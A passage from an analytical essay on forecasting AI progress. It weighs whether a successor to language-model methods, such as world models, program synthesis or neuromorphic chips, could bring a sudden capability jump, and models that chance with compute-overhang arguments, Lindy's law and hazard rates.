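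Scott Alexander expects a new paradigm to make little difference to the trend. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he argues that AI companies will not risk pursuing one while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalls, he expects the companies to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already know about until one works. He thinks the new paradigm would most likely start "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate".

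This describes the replacement of a method that has stalled, but several earlier changes of method came while the existing one was still improving. Transformers replaced LSTMs when LSTMs could still benefit from more compute, though more slowly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models while other models were still getting better. Alexander counts both the transformer and reasoning among the landmark discoveries on the road to modern AI. A new method can overtake a working one at any time, so a forecaster who waits for language models to stall would get no warning of it.

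He gives little reason why the rate should stay the same either. It might stay the same if growth in compute drove progress under both methods and each tenfold increase produced about the same gain. But reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as other models on Epoch AI's index. Superconductors are closer to his case, because the old materials had nearly reached their theoretical limit. After a new class of materials appeared in 1986, the record soon jumped far ahead of the trend and then kept rising much faster than before.

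The stall could also last longer than a few months if Alexander is wrong to assume that somebody has already proposed a replacement that works. His claim is useful as a reply to people who think the failure of language models would delay AGI indefinitely, but much less useful for estimating the rate of progress after a change of method.

### How much compute does it take to invent a method?

If only companies with enormous clusters could discover a new method, its arrival would depend partly on the compute trend. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute used in the published experiments for each one. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to either the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 or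 eight H100s, a common data-centre chip.

The transformer was one of the discoveries that took relatively little compute. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the models in their paper and trained them on a single machine with eight chips. One RTX 4090, the gaming GPU in Byrnes's example, could do the same arithmetic in under a week at full speed. A quarter of the 36 improvements used a negligible number of operations because they only made existing calculations run better, though some still needed many chips for testing.

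These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the researchers built on, and later tests on large models. The compute required has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that used negligible compute. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which would put such experiments beyond most small groups.

A small group might also invent a method but lack the compute to show how good it was. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the largest gains come from advances that pay off only with a lot of compute. A lack of compute would be less of an obstacle for Byrnes's method, which he expects to need little of it at any stage.

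### The compute overhang

Developers may be able to scale up a promising new method very quickly by using data centres built for the old one. Forecasters call this stock of available compute an "overhang". Suppose researchers discovered a new method today using 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of experiments, as they did the transformer. The largest training runs now use about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 2.5 million times as much. If compute had to grow from the smaller amount to the larger at fivefold a year, it would take about nine years. Because the data centres already exist, developers would need only the time to adapt the method and train the model.

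Reasoning models had an overhang of this kind. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, the reasoning part of training typically used 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. Developers were increasing the compute for reasoning tenfold every three to five months. At tenfold every four months, the hundredfold to thousandfold increase needed to roughly close this gap takes 8 to 12 months. At the fourfold yearly growth of training compute as a whole, it would take more than three years, and up to five. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* therefore predicted that growth in reasoning compute might slow to the general rate within about a year, once developers had used up the overhang.

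A method discovered later can also bring a larger gain. Forethought gives the example of a method that would make training three times as efficient today but 100 times as efficient after years of growth in compute. Its advantage would be easier to notice by then, even in a clumsy first version.

Alexander also relies on the overhang. He notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but says that most of this time went into scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat. That is partly right, but his own list of landmark discoveries includes training on human feedback in 2022, so some of the five years went into research that spare chips would not have replaced.

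The chips also aren't really spare. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that several leading AI companies worried they had bought too little compute to meet demand. A new method would have to take chips from serving paying customers or training the next language model. It might not need many at first, since 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is still 25,000 times as much compute as the transformer's inventors used. A method that also needed new kinds of data, or chips of a different design, would take longer.

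The effect of the overhang depends on how much compute the first impressive system uses. If it needed 2 × 10²² FLOP, Byrnes's guess for human-level AI, the largest training runs could use 5,000 times as much. That is enough for every row of the table except the slowest. If it needed 10²⁵ FLOP, as Greenblatt's account makes more likely, developers could increase its compute only tenfold before they had to build more data centres. With large clusters, they would have seen the method work earlier, while it was still inefficient, leaving less room for a jump afterwards.

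### What would tell the two views apart?

| Observation | If Byrnes is right | If Greenblatt is right |
|---|---|---|
| Compute behind the first impressive system | Perhaps ten data-centre chips for a few weeks | A large cluster |
| Effect of adding parts of the new method to language models | Little or none | A measurable improvement |
| Time from first impressive results to superintelligence | Two years at most, perhaps only days | Longer, with several useful versions on the way |
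| Use before superintelligence | None, or only in niches such as robotics | Substantial, including in AI research |

Experiments that combine the two kinds of system could give the earliest evidence, because researchers can run them before the new method is impressive by itself. A clear improvement would support Greenblatt's view, but a failure would be weaker evidence against it, since the researchers might have combined the systems badly or chosen the wrong method.

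If a new kind of AI did valuable work across many fields for several years without becoming superintelligent, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. Success in robotics alone would not be, because his view allows for it. A lack of promising alternatives is not good evidence for either view, because Byrnes expects his method to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, and Greenblatt would also expect to see little if the method were still many years away.

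## Who is looking for a successor, and would it escape the compute trend?

Several research groups are working on possible successors to today's language models. Most of these successors still use deep learning, and many also use the transformer. The table compares five of the main research programmes.

| Programme | What it would replace | Does it keep deep learning? | Saving its supporters emphasise |
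|---|---|---|---|
| Learned world models | Prediction of text or pixels | Yes | Smaller models, faster planning |
| Learning from experience | Human text as the main source of knowledge | Yes | Less human data |
| Continual learning | Weights that stay fixed after training | Usually | Less retraining |
| Program synthesis | Answers that come straight from a network | Partly | Fewer examples |
| Neuromorphic computing | Conventional chips and continuous signals | Sometimes | Less energy |

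### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next, often as the result of an action. Yann LeCun left Meta to build such models at a startup, AMI Labs, and considers large language models a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). On its website, AMI Labs argues that predicting raw data works very well for language but badly for data from cameras and other sensors, because much of what they record is unpredictable. A program that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess how every leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each image into a compact numerical description and predicts the next description instead of the next image.

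Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, built a simple version with two parts. An encoder with about 5 million weights turns a video frame into a list of numbers. A predictor with about 10 million weights takes that list and an action, and predicts the list for the next frame. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × penalty,

where the prediction error is the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the encoder could give every frame the same list, which would make prediction perfect and useless. The penalty measures how far the lists depart from a bell-shaped distribution along 1,024 random directions. Identical lists do badly on this measure, so training spreads them out.

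To plan, the program encodes the current view and a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of many sequences of actions and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. After carrying out the first few actions, it plans again.

LeWorldModel trains on one GPU in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder, partly because it encodes each frame in about 200 times fewer tokens. But the test tasks are small control problems, such as pushing a block into place, and the comparison is with another world model, so the results don't show how much compute a system of this kind would need to match a language model. LeWorldModel also uses transformers for both of its parts.

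Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports a bolder comparison, which LeCun and Randall Balestriero published in October 2026. In their study, a small model given plenty of data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If both models had trained on the same amount of data, their training compute would differ by about the same factor, which is nearly three years of progress at tenfold yearly growth. The difference in size alone doesn't establish such a gap in compute, and a model with a better picture of the world can't necessarily write software or prove theorems.

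JEPA models have also been growing. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of video, then used a small amount of robot data. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such models follow a compute trend by training transformers with 22 million to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The largest run used 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute in the largest language model runs.

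Zholus and colleagues fitted several curves to models with up to 2 billion weights and used them to predict the errors of the two larger models. The most accurate was

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C).

Here the exponent changes with compute. With the values fitted to recordings from a real robot arm, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the error above the floor by about 46% when starting from 10²⁰ FLOP, and by about two thirds when starting from 10²² FLOP. However, the largest models are already close to the estimated floor, so extra compute alone would now bring little improvement on this measure.

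More data might help. The training set contained 6,692 hours of recordings that included the robots' actions. A thousand robots recording at once could produce that much in under seven hours, though matching the variety of the existing data would take longer.

In a simulated kitchen, particular abilities appeared at fairly definite amounts of compute. At about 10²⁰ FLOP, models learned to move a robot's arm to a chosen position, and at about 3 × 10²⁰ they learned to do so while holding an object. Reaching around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. No model could push an object towards a target below about 10²² FLOP.

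On a real robot, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. A rival model that follows written instructions succeeded in 53% of attempts at the last task but never at the lifting task. The two models were trained differently and received their goals in different forms, so the comparison is rough.

The compute trend was much weaker under the first training recipe, which trained models to predict only two steps ahead. Smaller models often beat larger ones at reaching around the obstacle. Zholus and colleagues then changed the last phase of training to predict ten steps ahead and added sharper images. This took more compute per step and became worthwhile only above about 10²¹ FLOP, but it also lowered the estimated floor. Researchers who had tested the new recipe only on small models would probably have rejected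 it.

These results suggest that under LeCun's approach, AI would still depend on compute but would no longer follow the scaling laws for text. Forecasters could fit a new curve, as Zholus and colleagues did for robots, but they still wouldn't know which point on it corresponds to AGI.

### Learning by acting, remembering and searching

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data cannot take AI far beyond what people already know. The agents they propose would act over long periods and learn from measurable outcomes, such as exam results or health readings, instead of human ratings. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence.

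Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by trial and error. AlphaProof still uses deep learning, and while they say that systems will depend less on human data, they don't claim that training will take less compute. Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argues that the methods that succeed in the long run are general ones that can use ever more computation.

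Genewein and colleagues think that data from a system's own interactions may make up for a shortage of human text. In a simulator, more compute produces more experience, so the compute trend would still be a useful guide. Outside a simulator, more chips don't shorten a month-long experiment, although a company can run many experiments side by side.

Continual learning would let a model keep learning after its release. Simply continuing to train a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One possible remedy is a separate long-term memory. *The Post-Transformer Era*, by genfutures, describes a model with such a memory that researchers tested at about 1.3 billion weights, and notes that nobody has worked out how it should choose what to keep.

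DeepMind's report classifies continued learning as an evolution of the current paradigm, but such learning could still make forecasts based on the size of training runs inaccurate. A model that kept learning would become more capable after its training run ended, and how much it improved might depend on how widely people used it.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, founded the company Ndea with Mike Knoop in 2025 to work on program synthesis. A program synthesiser looks for a short program that turns each example input into the correct output, then runs that program on new inputs. Few short programs fit even a handful of examples, so a synthesiser can learn from very little data.

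The search takes the most compute. If each step of a program can be any of 20 instructions, there are about 10 trillion possible ten-step programs. Chollet's approach uses a neural network to narrow the search to the most promising instructions, much as AlphaGo's policy network narrowed its search to promising moves. If the network left three instructions per step, only about 59,000 ten-step programs would remain, but there would still be about 3.5 billion twenty-step programs.

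Chollet wants to build a system that learns from as few examples as people need. Such a system could require far less compute for training but more for each new problem. Researchers have mostly tested program synthesis on small, exactly specified tasks, such as puzzles and spreadsheet formulas. These tests give little evidence of how much compute it would need to do everything a language model does.

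Neuromorphic engineers build chips that work more like the brain. An artificial neuron on such a chip stays inactive until the spikes it receives add up to a threshold, so the network uses little energy when most of its neurons are inactive. Intel's Hala Point, a machine announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. It has 128 billion connections, about one for every 800 synapses in the human brain.

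These machines are promoted mainly for saving energy, not for needing fewer operations to learn. Many researchers also train spiking networks with a modified version of the usual procedure for adjusting weights. A successful neuromorphic chip might therefore mainly provide more computation per dollar or per watt, and compute-based forecasts already include the price of computation. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would be a bigger break from the compute trend, because it depends on a new learning algorithm and could run on ordinary chips.

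### A bet on the transformer

The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most natural language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 (Manifold, *Is attention all you need?*). Frankle bet that it would and Rush that it would not.

With less than a month left, Frankle looks very likely to win, since most leading models still use the transformer. In November 2025, 19 forecasters answering a similar question on Metaculus gave a 98% chance that transformers would still lead. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, put the chance at only 64% in April 2026. One trader there had stopped betting against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly give up looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead.

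The words "transformer-like" also favour Frankle. Transformers need a lot of memory for long inputs. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 320 gigabytes just to keep track of a million tokens. Developers have responded by modifying attention. DeepSeek 3.2, for example, learns which earlier tokens to ignore. Some apparent alternatives to the transformer are mathematically equivalent to simplified forms of attention, so even a successful rival might count as transformer-like.

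Frankle could win the bet even if AI entered a new paradigm. Reasoning models changed how developers train and use language models, and RoboJEPA doesn't predict text, but both are transformers.

### Could AI systems find the successor?

AI systems might discover the next method themselves. They have recently found better algorithms for several classic problems, and the Fourier transform is one of the best documented cases. It separates a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies, and MRI scanners, mobile phones and much scientific software depend on it. The fast Fourier transform, the standard method since 1965, needs on the order of N log N operations for N samples, and nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary.

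In November 2026 OpenAI proved that only about N × √(log N) operations are necessary, as *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains. The proof uses a standard theoretical model in which each operation takes two available numbers, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. It shows that a method using nearly this few operations exists and that no method can do better. OpenAI wrote the main results in Lean, and within a day an independent blogger had rebuilt the formal proof and found no gaps.

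The practical benefit is small. With a million samples, log N is roughly 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so a perfect implementation would run only four to five times faster. The proof also does not give the size of the new method's constant factor. If that factor were ten times larger than the standard method's, the new method would be faster only when √(log N) exceeded 10, which takes about 10³⁰ samples. The theoretical model also leaves out the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which is most of the running time in real programs.

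But theoretical results can improve quickly. In October, OpenAI published a method that lowered the exponent of the logarithm by only 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, that would save about three operations in every ten trillion. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result "of absolutely no practical value, for now" but wondered whether the small saving would grow. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI had halved the exponent.

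vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) describes most of the recent AI discoveries of this kind as "galactic", meaning that their constant factors are too large for them to help at any practical size. One of the discoveries on its list is a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^(9/4) steps. The ordinary method takes about n³. Neural networks spend most of their time on this operation, so a practical version could matter a great deal. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the exponents alone imply a thousandfold saving, or three years of progress at tenfold yearly growth. A constant factor of a thousand would cancel all of it. Even a practical version would make deep learning cheaper without replacing it.

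Another result on the list removes an argument against faster attention. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the time attention takes must grow with the square of the input's length, unless the strong exponential time hypothesis is false. That hypothesis is a well-known conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. AI systems have now disproved the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which follows from the strong version, so the strong version must be false too. Somebody still has to find a faster form of attention that works well in a language model.

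Nobody can specify a better learning method in advance the way mathematicians could specify a better Fourier transform. The mathematicians knew exactly what it had to calculate and how to count the operations, and a computer could check the proof. The value of a learning method depends on the data, the tasks and the amount of compute, so researchers have to train models and see what they can do. Small experiments can also mislead them, as the RoboJEPA results show.

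In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) draws a related distinction between AI as a tool for a well-defined task and AI as a research assistant that explores an open problem. Jeannot gives two examples of AI as a research assistant. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours and about thirty attempts to solve a combinatorics problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in a plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply.

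These were real discoveries, but people had chosen and defined both problems. Jeannot considers it unproven that AI can make discoveries that change a paradigm.

### Does AI research favour small improvements?

Jeannot thinks one advantage of language models is that they know every discipline at once, which should help them combine distant ideas. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, give a reason to doubt that such combinations produce breakthroughs. They analysed 41 million scientific papers from 1965 to 2024. For each, they measured how unusual its combination of references was and how often later researchers cited it instead of the work it built on.

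The two measures were negatively correlated. Papers that combined distant ideas tended to extend the dominant ones, while papers that replaced a dominant idea usually dealt with the same topic as the idea they replaced. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, for example, cited only seven works, all conventional choices for a young logician. A successor to the transformer would likewise have to do the same job better, and an unusual mixture of ideas might not be enough.

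This evidence is indirect because it covers science in general and relies on citations. Li and colleagues also found that new methods replace their predecessors more often than new theories do, which is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for a new learning method.

AI agents can already make small improvements to AI. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* describes an agent that adjusted the code for training a model and found about 20 changes that together gave an 11% gain. At tenfold yearly growth, such a gain saves two to three weeks. Hundreds of agents doing this work could speed up progress considerably without producing a new paradigm. They would be even less likely to produce one if companies judged them by short experiments, in which an unfamiliar method looks worse than a well-tuned old one.

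Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar concern in their model of self-improving AI. They distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broader abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy. AI could become much better at narrow tasks while its broader abilities improve slowly. It might also help with only certain kinds of algorithmic improvement.

### Better algorithms that have to wait for compute

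An AI system that did find much better algorithms might not be able to use them straight away. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, suppose that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency directly speeds up further improvements by s%, and raises AI capability by c%. Suppose also that a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by r%. With compute and human staff fixed, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

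s + r × c > 1.

With the invented values s = 0.5 and r = 0.8, progress accelerates if capability is efficiency A multiplied by training compute T, because c is 1 and the total is 1.3. In the extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T, so raising A above T has no effect. Once A exceeds T, c falls to zero, the total falls to 0.5, and the rate of improvement starts to decline. Automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but these would not produce more capable AI until developers had more compute for training.

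The truth is probably less extreme, because only some improvements depend on scale. But the largest known change in language model architecture, from LSTMs to transformers, did depend on it. Cunningham and colleagues also note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growth in compute, which shortages of power or capital could slow.

Compute could hold back the research as well. More capable AI can propose more ideas, but if testing each one takes a large training run, the supply of chips limits the number of tests. If new methods showed their advantages on a small computer, automated researchers could test many of them and use the best one without waiting for larger data centres.

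The search is also becoming cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a search for new learning methods that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Growth in compute could therefore lead to the earlier discovery of a new method, even if the method itself needed very little compute.

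## How should forecasters treat a jump tied to no compute threshold?

Effective compute grows at a fairly steady rate, so a forecaster can estimate when it will have increased a millionfold. This trend is a poor guide to when somebody will find an idea that takes little compute to discover, and about half of the pretraining improvements that Barnett studied would have been possible with only eight modern chips. A forecaster can still estimate the hazard rate of a jump, which is the chance that it will happen in a given year if it has not happened already.

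The hazard rate, h, is hard to choose, but if it stays constant, the chance of going t years without a jump is easy to calculate as e^(−ht). If h is 3% a year, that chance is 97% after one year, 74% after ten and 22% after fifty.

### What the historical record can support

AI Impacts' rate of about one large jump per thousand years cannot serve as h, because it leaves out jumps worth less than a century of progress. A better starting point is the share of progress that came from large, robust jumps, which was 16% on a logarithmic scale.

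Suppose the same share applies to AI methods. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, they gain one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year, and jumps supply an average of 0.16 orders of magnitude a year. A thousandfold jump is three orders of magnitude, so one would come about every 19 years, or with a chance of roughly 5% a year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a thousandfold jump would come about every 39 years, or with a chance of roughly 2.5% a year.

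Both figures are probably too high, since people had suggested many of those technologies because they looked discontinuous. In an online debate about AI progress, one participant, who admitted to having no deep knowledge of the subject, guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of progress on the computing problems people care about. That share would give hazards of about 3% and 1.6%. Jumps might also be smaller than a thousandfold and more frequent.

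AI's own record is too short to narrow the range much. Neither the transformer nor reasoning models brought an immediate gain close to a thousandfold. If there has been no such jump since 2010, an annual hazard of 3% is easily consistent with the record, since it gives a 62% chance of sixteen years without one. Even a hazard of 10% gives a 20% chance. The chance falls below 5% only when the hazard exceeds about 19%, so the record is good evidence against a thousandfold jump every few years but weak evidence about rarer ones.

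### Lindy's law

Forecasters can also estimate the wait for a new paradigm from the time since the last one. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In his May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies it to the nine years since the transformer and the sixteen years since the start of modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

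The law follows from an assumption about when the forecaster asks. Imagine that the forecaster asks at a random moment in the gap between two paradigm shifts. The fraction of the gap that has already passed, u, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If a years have passed, the whole gap is a/u years long, and the remaining wait is a/u − a. That wait is longer than t years when u is less than a/(a + t). Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is simply

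P(wait longer than t) = a / (a + t).

Setting the right-hand side to 75% gives t = a/3, so there is a 25% chance of a shift within that time. The median wait is a.

| Last comparable shift | Years since (a) | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 16% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 60% |

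Alexander uses the first two rows to argue that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should expect a 25% chance of getting it within three to five years. His list of landmark discoveries includes reasoning models, but he doesn't do the calculation for them. If a shift as large as reasoning models is enough, the next one will probably arrive within two years.

The rows describe events of different sizes, so they don't contradict one another, but none gives the chance of a thousandfold jump. The transformer's immediate gain was worth between one and three years of progress, and the gain from reasoning about a year or less. Under Lindy's law the hazard is 1/(a + t), which for a shift like the transformer is now 11% a year. A forecaster who gives a thousandfold jump a hazard of 3% a year implicitly assumes that about one in four shifts like the transformer will be that large, although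 the transformer was not.

The hazard under Lindy's law also falls over time, and would be 5.6% after nine more years without a shift. Forecasters can reach the same formula by assuming a constant hazard of completely unknown size and lowering their estimate of it after each year without a shift. Very long waits remain likely enough to make the average wait infinite, so forecasters should use the median.

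Lindy's law assumes that the forecaster asks at a random moment, which is its weak point. Alexander's list has no landmarks between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and the next landmark in 2010. In 2009, the law would have given a 2.3% chance of another landmark within a year, just before one arrived. Someone who asked in every year of that gap would have found the remaining wait longer than the predicted median in the first half and shorter in the second, so the law works on average. But people ask about new paradigms more at some times than at others, and they usually know more than the date of the last one.

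Far more people now work on AI, and Alexander thinks this makes Lindy's law a useful upper bound on the wait for a jump. He argues that in most fields, growth in the number of researchers makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, so the time between advances stays about the same. That argument supports a constant hazard rather than Lindy's law, under which the expected wait grows with every year that passes.

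A forecaster could account for the growing number of researchers by measuring the wait in research effort instead of years. If effort doubled every three years (a hypothetical rate), the nine years since the transformer would contain as much effort as 3.8 years at today's pace. Lindy's law would then give a 25% chance of a similar shift within about thirteen months, and a median wait of 2.7 years. This assumes that the next idea takes no more effort to find than the last, so it probably overstates how much the extra researchers shorten the wait.

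### What experts expect

In the surveys that forecasters usually cite, respondents estimate when AI will reach a certain ability, by any route. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast in the latest large survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The researchers answered in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

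These answers are also unstable. The median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Assuming a constant hazard, the implied rate rose from 1.8% a year to 2.9%. Rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the goal is defined the same way. And these rates cover both gradual progress and jumps, so they can't be used directly as h.

Estimates of the chance of a jump are informal. In another online discussion, one participant gave about a 10% chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough, made over about a month, would turn much weaker AI into very powerful AI. They also gave about a 40% chance, with a good deal of uncertainty, that by the time very powerful AI emerged, a method invented within the previous year would have sped up progress substantially, perhaps only briefly. They thought breakthroughs usually develop in steps, partly because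 companies test a new method on a small scale before using it in a large training run.

The 10% is the chance that powerful AI arrives in this way at all, so converting it to a yearly rate requires an estimate of when powerful AI would otherwise arrive. If that would take six years, a 10% chance that a jump comes first corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1.8% a year. If it would take twenty years, the rate is about 0.5%. Two forecasters who agree on the 10% can therefore disagree about how likely a jump is next year.

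Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a new brain-like method, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that it is "probably 5–25 years" away, but adds that nobody really knows. If his median were 15 years, the middle of that range, a constant hazard would be 4.6% a year. But his range implies little chance of AGI in the first five years, so the hazard would have to start below 4.6% and rise.

Most of these figures fall between 1.5% and 5% a year. They are all partly guesses, and their rough agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. Still, 3% is a reasonable value to try in a forecast.

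### Adding a jump to the trend

A capability that needs a million times today's effective compute is six years away if effective compute grows tenfold a year. A thousandfold jump would bring it three years closer.

A jump in the first three years would bring the capability forward to year three. It could not arrive sooner, because ordinary growth would still have to supply the other factor of a thousand. After year three, ordinary growth would already have supplied it, so a jump would bring the capability at once. From year three until just before year six, the chance that the capability has arrived is therefore

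P(arrival by year t) = 1 − e^(−0.03t).

This probability is 8.6% at year three and 16.5% just before year six. In the remaining 83.5% of cases, no jump comes before then and the capability arrives on trend in year six.

The median date does not move, and the average date moves by only four and a half months. A forecast that gave only the median would therefore hide the possibility of a jump. But a one-in-twelve chance that the capability will arrive in half the expected time may matter to anyone who has to prepare for it.

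A larger jump would not change the total chance of early arrival. If the new method closed the whole gap at once, as Byrnes expects, the chance of arrival before year six would still be 16.5%. Some of that chance would shift to earlier years, with a 3% chance of arrival in the first year and nearly 6% within the first two.

Real trend forecasts give a range of dates rather than a single year. If a jump would close the whole gap and is independent of the trend, the forecaster can find the chance that the capability has not arrived by a given year by multiplying the chance that the trend has not reached it by the chance that no jump has happened. For example, if the trend alone gives a 50% chance of arrival by year six and the chance of no jump by then is 83.5%, the chance that the capability has not arrived is 0.5 × 0.835, or about 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that it has.

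The speed of the trend matters more than the exact size of the jump. If the trend would close the gap in only two years, the chance of a jump coming first would be 5.8%. The next table varies only the growth of effective compute, keeping the millionfold gap, the thousandfold jump and the 3% hazard fixed. It counts only the first jump.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Arrival on trend | Chance that a jump brings it forward | Average time saved |
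|---|---|---|---|
| 50× | 3.5 years | 10% | under 2 months |
| 10× | 6 years | 16.5% | 4.5 months |
| 4.5× | 9.2 years | 24% | 10 months |
| 2× | 20 years | 45% | 3.6 years |

A slower trend leaves more time for a jump to happen first. It also means the jump saves more years of growth. A thousandfold gain equals ten years of growth if effective compute doubles each year, but less than two years if it grows 50-fold a year.

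Jumps matter most if the trend stalls permanently. Karnofsky's soft upper bound, which depends on brute force eventually becoming affordable, would then no longer hold. If no more than a thousandfold gain remained when the trend stalled, reaching the capability would take one jump, with a median wait of 23 years. If the whole millionfold gap remained, it would take two jumps, with a median wait of about 56 years.

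A forecaster who is unsure whether the trend will stall can weight each case by its probability. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the trend continues and delivers the capability within ten years, and a 25% chance that it stalls at a point where a single jump would be enough to deliver it. Without jumps, the chance of arrival within ten years is 75%. A 3% annual hazard of a jump raises it to about 81%, with all of the increase coming from the stall case.

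### Is the hazard constant and independent?

Nobody knows the true value of h, and using an average in its place causes a small error in a short forecast but a large one after a stall. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 6% or zero, because a low-compute method might not exist. The average is still 3%, and the chance of a jump within six years falls only slightly, from 16.5% to 15.1%. But if the trend stalled one jump short of the capability, the chance of reaching it within 23 years would fall from 50% to 37.5%, and would never exceed 50% over any period.

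The hazard might also rise. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In its model, progress would therefore keep accelerating once AI systems did the research themselves. If the discovery of new paradigms sped up in the same way, the effect could be large. For example, a hazard that started at 3% a year and doubled every two years would give a 45% chance of a jump within six years. But automated research would also speed up ordinary progress, so the trend might reach the capability before most of that extra chance had accumulated.

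It would be hard to tell from past discoveries whether the hazard was rising. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model research as a series of ideas, each of which makes the next one arrive a little sooner on average. They calculate how many ideas an observer would have to see to distinguish this from a constant rate of discovery. With a 5% chance of error, the number is roughly

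3.2 / ℓ^(2/3),

where ℓ is the amount that each idea adds to the natural logarithm of the rate. If each idea raised the rate by 10%, an observer would need about 15 ideas. If each raised it by 1%, the observer would need about 69. This is the best case, because it assumes that the observer sees every idea when it arrives and knows the original rate. Alexander's list has only six landmarks in about seventy years, so it can't settle the question.

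The model also gives a result resembling Lindy's law. If the strength of the feedback is uncertain and might be barely enough to cause runaway progress, the chance of waiting longer than t falls in proportion to 1/t. The average wait is then infinite, even if runaway progress is certain to happen eventually.

A curve that fits past acceleration well can still give a useless date. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 three researchers fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth had slowed long before it.

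The assumption that jumps are independent of the trend is also doubtful. Alexander expects AI companies to take up new paradigms only if scaling stops working. If a stall raised the annual chance of a jump from 3% to 10%, the median wait would fall from 23 years to seven. If he is right, the chance before a stall should perhaps be below 3%, since companies would be ignoring most alternatives.

A forecaster should also choose a separate hazard for each cause of a stall. If language models stopped improving while money and chips remained plentiful, researchers would have a reason to try something else and the resources to do it. If investors lost interest or chips became scarce, there would be fewer researchers and fewer experiments. A hazard of 1% a year would give a median wait of 69 years.

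### Early signs in small experiments

Forecasters can also revise h as evidence comes in. A method with a steeper scaling curve than the transformer's would be an early sign of a jump, and researchers can check for this by training both designs at several sizes. If the new method's advantage grew by 20% with each tenfold increase in compute, it would triple between 10²⁰ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

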